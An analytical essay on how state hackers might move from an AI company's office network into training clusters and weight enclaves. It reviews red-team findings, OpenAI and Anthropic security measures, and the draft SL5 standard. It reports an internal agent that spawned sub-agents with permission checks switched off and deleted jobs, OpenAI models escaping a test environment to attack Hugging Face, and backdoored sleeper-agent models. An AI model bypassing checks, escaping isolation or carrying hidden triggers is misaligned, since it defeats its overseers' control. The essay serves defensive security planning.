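All three organisations lost control of their office directory, but this is weak evidence about the true rate. Even in a random sample, three out of three would happen about one time in 20 if the true rate were only 37 per cent. The sample also wasn't random, because CISA probably publishes the exercises that offer the most lessons. CISA's broader remark in its November 2024 advisory is more useful. It wrote that getting into the directory is "not unusual for most" of its red team's exercises, and that defenders who can protect and monitor it well are rare.

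Testers have some advantages over a state. The organisations' representatives gave them targets and, in one case, lists of network addresses, and the testers faced no risk of arrest. But testers have to avoid damage and finish within months, while a state that fails in the first three months can keep trying.

Suppose an intruder's chance of crossing is 5 per cent in any three months. Over two years, the chance of crossing at least once is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34 per cent. At 20 per cent per quarter, it is 83 per cent. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that each quarter is an independent attempt. That assumption is too pessimistic if the boundary has no usable path, because the intruder would fail every time. It fits better if the intruder is waiting for a mistake, such as a password saved in the wrong place.

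### CISA's yearly figures

CISA also assesses the security of many organisations every year, and its summaries appear to provide the missing success rates. CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024), a chart summary covering 145 assessments, gives a "success rate" for each technique. The highest for lateral movement is 26.55 per cent, for logging in with a stolen password that is still scrambled. A reader could easily conclude from this that lateral movement usually fails.

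But the lateral-movement figures add up to about 100 per cent, as they would if each were a technique's share of all the successful moves. A longer companion analysis, CISA's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024), supports this reading. Where the chart gives a 41 per cent success rate for entering with valid accounts, the analysis says these accounts were responsible for 41 per cent of successful attempts. The figures therefore show which methods worked most often, but not how often testers managed to move through a network, let alone cross into an enclave. (The analysis counts 143 assessments, two fewer than the chart, and doesn't explain the difference.)

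One figure in the analysis does show a share of organisations. In 89 per cent of the US Coast Guard's assessments, testers got into accounts that control a whole directory by cracking scrambled passwords. CISA doesn't say how many assessments there were, and they covered ports and other maritime sites, which may be less well defended than an AI company.

Strong passwords close this route but leave others open. In the 2022 exercise and the one published in November 2024, the testers cracked none of the service-account passwords they obtained (610 and 115, respectively) but still took over the directory.

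### Military networks

The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has sent red teams against American military networks for years. Edwards (2019), in *DoD’s Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Posture*, reported that the teams were finding the networks harder to breach in 2018, though the office thought attackers were improving at least as fast as the defenses.

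DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, which covers 2019 and draws on nearly 40 assessments of commands and services, warned of a "widening gap" between the Pentagon's red teams and hostile states. If even these testers are weaker than the attackers they imitate, a boundary that stopped testers in any of the exercises here may not stop a state.

DOT&E supported another 45 assessments in 2021, according to its *Cyber Assessment Program*. In its 2022 report, DOT&E wrote that years of its work support the assumption that adversaries have already breached the department's networks. This is evidence that large organisations, at least military ones, have intruders in their networks.

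A year later, DOT&E also described some "well-defended enclaves" that had gone through several rounds of testing and improvement. This is the most encouraging official finding for the argument that separation keeps intruders out, because it comes from people who were trying to break in. But "well-defended" isn't a measure of how often intruders were stopped, and the enclaves earned the description after repeated tests, whereas an AI company's new cluster will have had few or none on the day it opens. DOT&E added that long-running red teams could still target weaker parts of the military services.

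### Estimates by type of separation

The estimates below are judgements, because no source measures these rates. They assume that a state keeps a foothold in the office network for two years and tries to enter the enclave. They cover only entry to the enclave, except where they mention removing a model.

The intruders would probably get into a zone at least three times out of four if it is protected mainly by a firewall and its machines accept office accounts or connections from office administrators' computers. DigiNotar, the defence company and the Ukrainian power companies had this kind of separation, and in each case it failed within months. In CISA's exercises the testers took over the directory every time, which would give them access to any zone that accepts its accounts. The estimate would be lower if the defenders were likely to find the intruders early, but two of the three organisations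 in the exercises noticed almost nothing until somebody told them.

A zone with its own accounts and administration machines is much harder to enter, and the evidence is more mixed. Cloudflare's login checks held for ten days. Separate passwords held at the federal agency until the testers found some, and the industrial control network stayed out of reach throughout an exercise of about three months. But a key got out of Microsoft's isolated environment, and LastPass's attacker got in through an engineer's home computer. Any estimate of the intruders' chance of getting in between one in five and two in three is defensible, and much of that spread comes from what counts as "separate". In the 2022 exercise, the administrators had protected workstations, but the testers controlled those workstations through the device-management system. In a zone with that weakness, the chance is near the top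 of the range.

There isn't enough evidence to estimate how often malicious code gets into disconnected networks. It has got in more than once, and the 17 known malware frameworks suggest that several groups thought it worth trying. Nobody knows how many infected drives never reached their targets. In the only failed attempt in the exercises, the attackers waited several weeks for infected workstations to move, but their code may still have got in.

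Without an accomplice inside to carry out a large drive, the chance of intruders getting a whole model out of a disconnected network is probably below one in ten. This estimate is based more on the size of the weights than on any record of failed thefts.

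## What connects AI training clusters to the rest of the company today

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about their training clusters to show several possible routes into them from the office network. An intruder's chances depend heavily on whether a cluster has its own accounts and administration machines, which neither company has made clear.

The fullest description of a whole cluster is OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which is more than two years old and covers the company's research supercomputers as of June 2024. In 2025, Anthropic described the security measures behind its ASL-3 safeguards, which it applies to models that could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons. Both companies have published updates since.

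Clusters stay connected partly because people need what is inside them. Maginative's *OpenAI Calls for Evolution in AI Infrastructure Security* reports that weights must be online to run products such as ChatGPT and to support further research, which also makes them a target for hackers. According to OpenAI's June 2024 post, research also needs flexibility, and "in some cases it is vital to allow exceptions" to the security rules. The DigiNotar intruder got in and out through such exceptions.

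### Staff accounts and laptops

In 2024, OpenAI's research environment used a VPN and relied on Microsoft's Entra ID to check who was logging in. Under the clean source principle, anyone who controlled Entra ID also controlled the cluster. OpenAI therefore depended on Microsoft's security, and state hackers exploited Microsoft's identity systems twice in 2023.

OpenAI didn't say whether its office staff used the same Entra ID directory. If they did, an intruder who took over the directory, as CISA's testers did in all three exercises, could have added a researcher account or taken over an existing one.

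OpenAI's researchers requested access through AccessManager, a program the company wrote to handle permissions. Several people had to approve access to storage that contained weights, and the permission expired after a set time. These rules made one stolen account much less useful, but an intruder who controlled AccessManager could probably have given himself permission without anyone's approval.

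Anthropic has similar rules. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then times out. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic listed ten controls, several of which apply to laptops and logins:

- Only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights.
- Only approved programs can run on employees' devices.
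- Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials.

These controls would have made some of the earlier attacks harder. The LastPass attacker used an engineer's home computer, which Anthropic's systems should refuse. A developer at Safe ran a fake stock simulator, which would probably not be on a list of approved programs. But Volt Typhoon mostly used tools already on its victims' machines, and AI researchers need programs that run code they have just written. Anthropic claims only that its software controls block "less sophisticated malware".

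Anthropic's lists mention managed laptops, but not separate machines for administering the cluster. If an engineer uses the same laptop for email and for administering the cluster, an intruder who controls it is on an approved device in an approved location, and can wait for the engineer to log in, as happened at Safe. Neither company says whether the system that manages office laptops also manages the laptops of people with access to the weights. If it does, the second person's approval would be much less useful.

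AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are a newer way for an employee's account to act on a cluster. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that most internal users of its coding program, Claude Code, let it change code and run simple commands without approving each action. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next such report, describes an employee giving an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

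Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover any of these agents, so the company found out only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. No intruder was involved, but an intruder who had taken over the employee's account might have been able to do the same damage deliberately.

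### Code, packages and the scheduler

A training cluster needs a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines. OpenAI used Kubernetes, a common one, and limited what each user and job could do through it.

OpenAI configured the cluster from files in a code repository. Automated build systems applied those files whenever someone changed them, usually several times a day. An intruder who could change the files or the build systems could therefore change the cluster without logging in to it. OpenAI restricted access to the build systems and required several people to approve code before it went into use.

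Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically. However, an intruder on an engineer's laptop may be able to sign changes with the engineer's key. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that people review most of the significant code used directly in building models, but only some of the research code. An intruder on a researcher's laptop might therefore be able to run unreviewed code on the cluster as an ordinary experiment.

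Anthropic also runs automatic tests on some of its network boundaries to check that two machines can't exchange traffic if they aren't supposed to. Such a test might have caught the open path from DigiNotar's public web server to its office database, but only if someone had written down that the path shouldn't exist.

Much of the software on a cluster comes from outside the company. Anthropic lists compromised software libraries and tampered development tools among the main ways an attacker might get in, and it scans and verifies the packages it uses. Verification can show that a package is the one its publisher released, but that wouldn't have helped SolarWinds' customers, who received malware in SolarWinds' own updates.

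### Cloud providers and the management network

OpenAI's 2024 cluster ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, but OpenAI's post doesn't cover what Microsoft's administrators could do to the cluster. Anthropic requires outside companies that host its models to have security controls equivalent to its own, including protection against their own staff, but it can't make every host's security equally good. According to rud.is, Anthropic warned in its August 2026 report that attackers have more to target as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies.

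Anthropic is also building its own data centres. In October 2026, it added goals for their physical security and the security of the underlying machines, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. By owning the buildings, the company depends less on a cloud provider's staff but must protect more of the management equipment itself.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, explains why that equipment matters so much. It examines where common security standards fall short for data centres in which a single company trains its models. The management layer includes the scheduler, the systems that update firmware and configure the network, and the baseboard management controllers on the servers.

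An intruder on an ordinary server can interfere with that server's work, but one who reaches the management layer could install altered firmware across the cluster, because that layer can send commands to every server. FAI recommends isolating the management network and protecting it as strictly as the company's most privileged systems. Neither OpenAI's 2024 post nor Anthropic's ASL-3 measures mention baseboard controllers, so outsiders can't tell whether an office administrator's computer can reach them.

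### Heavy traffic inside the cluster

Segmentation is also harder inside a training cluster than in an office. During training, the chips constantly exchange results over a very fast internal network. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* argues that this makes ordinary segmentation and traffic inspection less useful, because the networks between AI chips have no suitable points for inspecting the data. Monitoring tools that work in an office may not keep up with the traffic. Defenders may also hesitate to stop a suspicious job because doing so wastes expensive computing time.

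This weakens the boundaries inside the cluster more than the one around it. Office staff send the cluster far less data than its chips send one another, so the company can still inspect traffic between the office network and the cluster. But an intruder who gets past the outer boundary may find little to stop them from moving around inside.

An intruder would probably look for checkpoints, the portable copies of a partly trained model that the cluster saves so it can resume after a failure. At 400 gigabits per second (an assumed speed for the internal network), a two-terabyte checkpoint takes 40 seconds to copy from one machine to another. Transfers of that size are normal inside a cluster, so the size of the weights helps defenders mainly when an intruder tries to move them out of the cluster.

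OpenAI's 2024 cluster could send data only to approved Internet destinations. DigiNotar's signing servers had a similar restriction, and the intruder took over one of the permitted destinations. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. In 2025 it called these limits "preliminary" and hoped eventually to set them low enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult.

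Anthropic hasn't published its limit on outgoing data. For the theft of a two-terabyte model to take at least 30 days, the company would have to set the limit at about 6 megabits per second in total. An intruder with two years would need only about 0.25 megabits per second, although the model would be out of date by the time the copy was complete. If the company serves customers from a different data centre, it also has to send finished models there, so the limit needs at least one exception large enough for a whole model.

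### What the companies changed in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences, which were growing more slowly than its exposure. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the results. The company cut the number of people and automated programs with permanent access to systems containing weights or customer data. It also set its clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, required internal services to verify one another's identity, and retired some services shared between systems.

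These are useful changes, but they also suggest that some clusters previously allowed outgoing traffic unless a rule forbade it. Anthropic doesn't say which systems shared the retired services, so it's unclear whether the office and the clusters depended on the same ones. Some automated programs presumably still have permanent access, and hardware keys won't protect their accounts, just as they didn't at Cloudflare.

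In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that OpenAI describes as "highly isolated" and attacked another company, Hugging Face. This shows that a developer can mistakenly believe that an environment is isolated.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes the changes that followed. OpenAI removed shared services that might have been vulnerable and reduced permanent privileges. It also designed new controls so that a compromised job or supporting service can't by itself give access to the Internet or other internal networks. Many jobs involving Astra, its newest model at the time, stayed paused until staff could move them to the stricter environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that the company restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after new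 safety and security requirements were in place.

OpenAI designed these measures mainly to keep a model or a compromised job from getting out. Some of them would also make it harder for an intruder already in the cluster to send data out. They do much less to stop someone who enters using an engineer's account and laptop. *Path to Astra* doesn't discuss staff accounts, laptops, suppliers or outsiders stealing Astra's weights, though SiliconANGLE reported in August that OpenAI planned to strengthen the encryption protecting them.

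The table compares what the companies' statements cover.

| Dependency | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025–2026 | OpenAI, August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff accounts | Entra ID; several approvals for access to weights | Hardware keys; second person's approval | Fewer permanent privileges |
| Laptops | Not mentioned | Managed devices and approved software only | Not mentioned |
| Code and build systems | Several approvals before use | Extra reviews for some changes; signed code | Not mentioned |
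| Outside software packages | Not mentioned | Scanned and verified | Not mentioned |
| Scheduler and jobs | Limited permissions and network access | Tighter isolation of jobs | Stronger isolation for untrusted code |
| Cloud provider's staff | Not mentioned | Equivalent controls required | Not mentioned |
| Baseboard controllers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A gap in the table doesn't show that a company has no protection, because both companies deliberately leave things out of these documents, which intruders read too. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report lists ten controls on the weights but redacts caveats about six of them, without identifying which six. OpenAI had a security consultancy test its research environment before the 2024 post, but the post doesn't give the results.

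Anthropic's training clusters almost certainly aren't air-gapped yet. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes of such networks to see how much they would slow its staff, and it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

### Estimates of current security

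Lisa Thiergart, the first author of the SL5 draft standard, was the speaker who mentioned weights on researchers' laptops in *Security*. In the same talk, in May 2025, she estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have been starting on SL4, and that some were well below the rest. She said this was her own estimate, because the companies don't publish their levels.

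Dean (2025) had reached a similar view a month earlier in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the forecasting scenario AI 2027. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 as of December 2024 and thought Google might be at level 3. His version of the scale is narrower than RAND's. Under his version, a company reaches a level if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching kind of attacker from stealing its best model's weights within two months.

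Dean's main reason was the risk from insiders. He assumed, without giving a source, that around 1,000 employees could interact with the weights in their daily research. If that was roughly right, the number also affects the risk from outside attackers. At the earlier illustrative chance of 1 per cent per person each year, at least one of 1,000 people would almost certainly have a compromised device. Even at 0.1 per cent per person, the chance of at least one compromised device would be about 63 per cent a year. Anthropic has since reduced the number of accounts with permanent access, but it hasn't published how many remain.

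*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) gives a more recent estimate, rating the leading companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3, but doesn't explain how it reached that rating. It notes that some of Anthropic's controls resemble SL4 measures, though Anthropic limits outgoing data through network settings, while SL4 calls for limits in hardware. The labs may have improved since Thiergart's talk, or the two estimates may differ only because different people made them.

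Anthropic's own admission is better evidence, because the company has little reason to understate its security. In August 2026, according to rud.is, Anthropic said its protections weren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine previously unknown flaws. It added that no leading AI developer could currently stop them. Anthropic can't know this for certain about its competitors.

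The hackers in the example would fall outside those protections for two reasons. They work for a state that is specifically targeting the company. They might also take over the account and laptop of someone with access to the weights, and their activity on the cluster would then look much like a sophisticated insider's. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

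Today's clusters probably fall between the two kinds of connected zone in the earlier estimates. If a cluster shares an identity or device-management system with the office, a state that has had access to the office network for two years would probably have about a three-in-four chance of getting in. If it shares neither, the range of one in five to two in three is more reasonable. After getting in, the state would still have to get the weights out.

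### Intrusions at AI companies

Public reports of intrusions at AI companies provide little evidence of how well the boundary around a training cluster works. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. Anonymous sources claim that the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Even if that's true, messages between researchers could help someone plan a later attack.

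Anthropic accidentally exposed internal information twice in March 2026, though neither lapse was an intrusion. A misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview, a model the company hadn't yet announced. Later that month, the company exposed the source code of Claude Code. Nothing in the published description of either lapse suggests that outsiders reached a training system. But Anthropic's staff use Claude Code on the company's research infrastructure, so a flaw found in the exposed code could help an attacker target them.

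In April 2026, outsiders used an unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. According to rud.is's summary of Anthropic's account, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic blocked the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The company says that nobody accessed the weights and that the requests went through the contractors' environment instead of its main service.

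*Closing the AI Security Gap* appears to describe the same incident. It reports a breach of Anthropic's systems in which an unauthorised group used access that the company had given to a contractor. Both accounts suggest that an outside company's access can lead to a protected model. But an API key only lets someone send the model requests and read its answers, not copy its weights or control the machines that train it. Neither account mentions an attempt to enter a training cluster, so the incident doesn't show whether the group could have got into one.

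## How a purpose-built enclave for weights would meet each route

A new cluster could avoid many of the links between today's clusters and the office. The most detailed public plan for one is the draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, which is only at version 0.1. Its target is a six-month switch to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so it focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

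OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief both contributed to the draft. Contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it, according to the acknowledgements, so neither company has promised to build such a site. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, says Thiergart's team is working with leading AI companies on prototypes of mock SL5 data centres. For now, anyone testing the reply has to compare a design on paper with real attacks.

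### A network with a second boundary inside it

The company would develop, train and internally use its models on what the draft calls the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. It could span several sites joined by encrypted links, so researchers in San Francisco could work on machines in another state. Each link would run through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a flaw. All equipment, including staff terminals, would stay in shielded rooms with interlocking doors and no wireless devices.

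Inside this network are the weight enclaves. They hold the most valuable models and every system that works directly on their weights. The draft calls the enclaves air-gapped too, but they take in code and requests from the wider SL5 Network and send answers back, so they do have a controlled connection. Stricter rules apply there:

- Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature can run.
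- Nobody can write and run code interactively.
- Two people must approve sensitive operations on weights, and at least one must have passed the highest of five levels of vetting.
- Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave.

Anything from outside the SL5 Network first goes to a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, where software screens it. People then review whatever the software flags, or a sample of it.

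The wider network is less strict because researchers need somewhere to experiment. Code that nobody has fully reviewed can run there in confined machines. Malware that crossed the outer boundary could therefore do more there than in an enclave, but it would still have to cross the inner boundary to reach the weights.

### The routes from earlier cases

| Route | Example | Main control in the draft | Effect |
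|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall exceptions | DigiNotar | No outside connections | Closed at the outer boundary, narrowed at the inner one |
| Shared accounts | Red-team exercises | No specific rule | Narrowed by the air gap |
| Staff machines | LastPass, Safe | Terminals only in guarded rooms | Closed for office and home computers |
| Leaked secrets | Microsoft | Keys inside the AI chips; two-person approval | Narrowed |
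| Removable media | GoldenJackal | Staging and signed code | Narrowed on the way in, largely open on the way out |

DigiNotar's intruder got in and out through connections that the firewall allowed. The SL5 Network has no connection to the office, so nobody can add a firewall exception between them. Researchers would probably ask for exceptions at the inner boundary instead, where they would want larger outputs and quicker approval of code. In their RAND report on research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow no exceptions to operating rules at their highest level of protection, even during an outage. A company that relaxed the rules whenever a training run was in trouble would gradually lose the benefit of the inner boundary.

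The enclave almost completely closes the route through staff machines. An engineer can't administer the cluster from home, as LastPass's engineer could, or from a laptop that also runs email and a stock simulator. This matters most with a large staff, since among 150 people with ordinary laptops, at least one laptop will almost certainly be compromised within two years. Visiting technicians remain a weakness, because the escort who must log what they do can't see what a program on a technician's laptop is doing.

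Microsoft's signing key may have left its isolated environment in a file that engineers needed for debugging. In an SL5 enclave, each AI chip would keep its keys in a protected store that the host computer can't read, so a copy of the host's memory shouldn't contain them. But today's commercial chips don't meet the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host's processor for part of their memory protection. Chipmakers must design such features in before production, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

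Without network cables, removable media become the obvious way in. An unsigned worm like the one GoldenJackal used shouldn't run in a weight enclave. It might run in the wider network if it got through staging, where screening focuses on material meant to mislead or corrupt AI models. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening for such material is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries".

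Weights can also leave on removable media. When a transfer is too big for the capped connection, the draft requires staff to carry it on encrypted drives. Someone can therefore legitimately carry a whole model out of the enclave, and the company has to rely on encryption, two-person approval and the honesty of the people involved. A leaked key would be most dangerous here, because a thief who had it would only need to copy the drive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a useful check at their highest level, where two people handle each transfer and someone inspects the drive and its contents before and after.

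Some routes don't fit the table. The draft does not settle how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several protected rooms share. The intruders at the smaller Polish heating plant entered through equipment that the plant's owners had probably never considered part of their network.

### Accounts and the office directory

The draft does not specifically require the SL5 Network to have user accounts separate from the office directory. Its chapter on identification contains a single control, which requires each AI chip in the weight enclaves to prove its identity and show that it is running approved software. For most other matters, including how people log in, the draft relies on existing American government baselines and leaves the detailed mapping to them for a later version. Those baselines may well require separate accounts, but a company that built only what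 the draft spells out could leave this route partly open.

The air gap makes the omission less serious than it would be in an ordinary cluster. A disconnected network can't check logins against the office directory, so it needs its own identity system. But if the company filled that system by copying the office directory, it would also copy any account that an intruder had added.

A false account in the directory wouldn't get anyone through a guarded door, so it would mostly help an accomplice who already works there, or malware that came in with other files. It could also undermine two-person approval. The draft lets a company enforce approval either by splitting a cryptographic key between people or through an approval system. An intruder who controls the directory can't produce the other half of a split key, but he might be able to create a second approver in the approval system.

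A company could fix this cheaply by creating every account inside the new network, in person, from a paper list of vetted staff. Emergency accounts need to be created the same way. Nevo lists alternative, less secure login schemes among the ways to steal weights, and a forgotten emergency password is a typical example.

### What a new enclave inherits

Most of what the company installs in a new building comes from its existing offices and suppliers, where intruders may have been active for years, so an existing compromise can carry over to the new site.

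The training code is probably the largest thing the new cluster would inherit from the office network. Engineers wrote it on office laptops, and a signature shows only that someone approved it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for reproducible builds at their fourth level of protection. Such builds let separate teams turn the same source code into identical programs and compare the results. This would expose a compromised build server but not an intruder's change to the source code, because every team would build from the same altered code.

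Somebody therefore has to read the source, which is practical only if there isn't much of it. At 200 lines an hour (an invented but plausible speed), one reviewer would need 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of work, to read a million lines, and about six weeks to read 50,000. The draft's rule that enclaves contain only the minimum necessary software helps, although a skilled attacker's change may look like an ordinary bug even to a careful reader.

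A system image is a copy of a complete installed operating system, which administrators use to set up many machines at once. If they make the image on a compromised office machine, every server in the cluster could have the intruder's software from its first day. They can avoid this by building new images on clean machines from the suppliers' original software.

The company can avoid reusing its old passwords in the enclave, but it also has to protect the new key that signs the enclave's code. If it creates or stores that key on an office server, an intruder there could sign his own programs and the enclave would accept them. The draft refers to an existing government control for managing signing keys but adds no rule about where to create this key.

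The company can't take back design documents that an intruder has already read, so it should choose defences that work even if he knows the floor plan and the administrators' names. Cloudflare's intruders, who had been reading internal documents and tickets, tried to access a data centre before it had opened. A company that hasn't started planning could plan the site on a small isolated network, but most will probably have exchanged hundreds of emails about the site before anyone thinks of this.

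The enclave would also depend on suppliers. The draft calls for physically inspecting critical hardware, testing a sample of AI chips before accepting them, and using more than one supplier where possible. These measures make tampering harder, but testing only a sample can miss a tampered chip.

Finally, the same people move to the new site. Under the draft, they fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and the company rescreens those at the highest level every 13 months. Private companies can't search government records as an intelligence agency can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that vetting is enough without government help. State privacy laws, including those of California and Illinois, may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff.

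The six-month target makes all of this harder. If a company builds the site early but moves its code, images and staff only after deciding to switch, it will have to check everything in a hurry. Tampered code that gets through would have to carry all its instructions with it, as Stuxnet did. This requirement hinders theft more than sabotage.

### The limit on outgoing data

The cap on outgoing data is the draft's most distinctive defence because it works even if nobody notices the intruder. The time to send a file, in seconds, is eight times its size in bytes divided by the rate in bits per second. The table gives this time for a two-terabyte model and for a ten-kilobyte file, which could hold several pages of research notes.

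| Limit | Two-terabyte model | Ten-kilobyte file |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | Under a millisecond |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | Under a millisecond |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 0.08 seconds |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 5 years | 0.8 seconds |

The draft doesn't set a figure and lists the right threshold as an open question. One megabit per second would be generous for people, since it carries about 20,000 words of plain text a second, roughly as much as 5,000 people can read. It would be tight for the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, AI models doing AI research. A thousand copies of a model, each writing 400 characters a second, would fill 3.2 megabits per second. If the limit were set at 3.2, an intruder who took over the whole connection could send out the weights in 58 days.

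The paper suggests ways to reduce the capacity needed. The enclave could remove a model's working notes from its answers, combine results before sending them, or send out only a research plan for weaker models to carry out. Systems that need a lot of data could also move inside the enclave, although this would add to the software there to review.

A thief may not need all two terabytes. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts a model to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality, and reduces the 185 days to 46. A company should therefore base the limit on the smallest version worth stealing. It also has to count data over months, because an intruder could send out a little each day, hidden among normal answers.

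However, weights that leak despite the cap reach only the wider SL5 Network. The intruder would still have to get them across the air gap, probably with an accomplice and a large drive. An intruder with such an accomplice might do better to target one of the encrypted drives that staff already carry.

### What the limit doesn't protect

A 256-bit encryption key can pass through even the slowest connection in the table in under three milliseconds, so the cap would not stop a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights from stealing the key.

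The cap also can't stop distillation, an attack on Nevo's list in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The copy is usually worse than the original and requires a great many answers, but those answers are much smaller than the weights and look like ordinary use.

Research secrets are a bigger gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A thief with the chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method can improve every model he trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights give him only one model.

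Such secrets can be tiny. The experts RAND consulted said that even the attention mechanism, the idea behind nearly all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Secrets also exist in code, chat messages, slides and people's heads, so a company can't lock them all in one room. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers at 46 companies tried to capture sensitive information just by looking around, and succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts.

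Intruders in an AI company's office network may therefore already be able to reach some of its most valuable material. The draft counts AI research among the assets to protect, and a company that moved its research into the SL5 Network would protect later discoveries much better, but it couldn't take back what intruders had already read. Storing the weights elsewhere doesn't protect that research, and a state with enough chips might settle for stealing the training methods and using them to train its own model.

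A limit on outgoing data also doesn't protect a model from tampering. An intruder could corrupt the training data, or change a few lines of code so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a particular signal. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" research, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, models learned to write flawed code when told that the year was 2024 instead of 2023, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. This suggests that a company might not be able to repair a model after someone has tampered with it. But the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so their work doesn't show that an outsider could do the same through a well-guarded pipeline.

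Signed code and staging are the draft's main protections against this, and both depend on reviewers recognising an attack. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends strong integrity checks on stored checkpoints and a response plan for poisoned ones. Such checks would detect changes made to a checkpoint after the cluster saved it, but not corruption of the training that produced it.

### Models that live outside

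The SL5 Network has no components that the public can reach, so a company can't serve customers from it. To sell access to a model, the company has to carry the weights out to a data centre with an Internet connection, and the model is then only as safe as that data centre. RAND's separate design for running finished models would protect the model better than an ordinary site, but customers would still need some connection to the model.

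Thiergart and colleagues have a partial answer. They expect a company whose models can automate AI research to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. Such a company could keep that model inside and sell a weaker one. This would work if their business forecast is right, but a company that has spent billions on a model will feel strong pressure to earn money from it.

Another gap is that the company trains its models on ordinary clusters until the new site opens. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a project description by its host organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that many people expect progress towards artificial general intelligence within one to three years. If they are right, some of the models most worth protecting could exist before any SL5 site does. Even with a site ready, the weights might stay on the old cluster for up to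 six months if the company decided to switch only after seeing what a new model could do.

### The cost to research

Isolation slows research. Researchers in a weight enclave couldn't fix a line of code and rerun it immediately, because every change would first need testing and a signature. Training across several sites would be even harder. The draft forbids direct network links between weight enclaves, so the sites might have to exchange results by transporting drives, perhaps once a day. The draft acknowledges that such training may prove infeasible.

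The rules on rooms could be as disruptive as the rules on code. Only people at the highest vetting level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Every terminal is in such a room, so a research group of 150 would need to get all its members through the strictest vetting or assign many escorts. If the company also protected research secrets to RAND's two highest levels, staff would lose outside AI coding assistants at the fourth level, and at the fifth they could no longer work on those secrets remotely and might have to live on site.

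Nobody has published a measurement of how much isolation would slow an AI company. If it cut the pace of work by a fifth (an invented figure), a year's work would take 15 months. At the rate of improvement that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a company three months behind would need about 30 per cent more computing power to match a rival that hadn't slowed down. That is a serious commercial disadvantage, though possibly a smaller one than losing the same methods to a rival that also has the chips to use them. The experts in RAND's study mostly agreed that strong protection against states was necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth it.

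The draft applies its strictest rules only to systems that handle the weights, so researchers could still try out ideas quickly in the wider network. AI companies can also run their own models inside the enclave, which would replace some of the outside tools that staff lose. But engineers use many other companies' products, and each supplier would have to agree to provide a version that works without the Internet.

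Another answer is to start before the need is urgent. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an online post for AI companies' security chiefs, argues that waiting would hurt productivity more, because engineers would have to accept whatever the company could put together quickly. A company that starts early can try different arrangements and drop the ones that don't work. The post suggests opening a new office for employees who like working from home. Under the draft, that office would need shielded walls, guarded entrances and at least two fully vetted people present whenever anyone was working there, so the company would have to start building it years before its researchers had to give up working from home.
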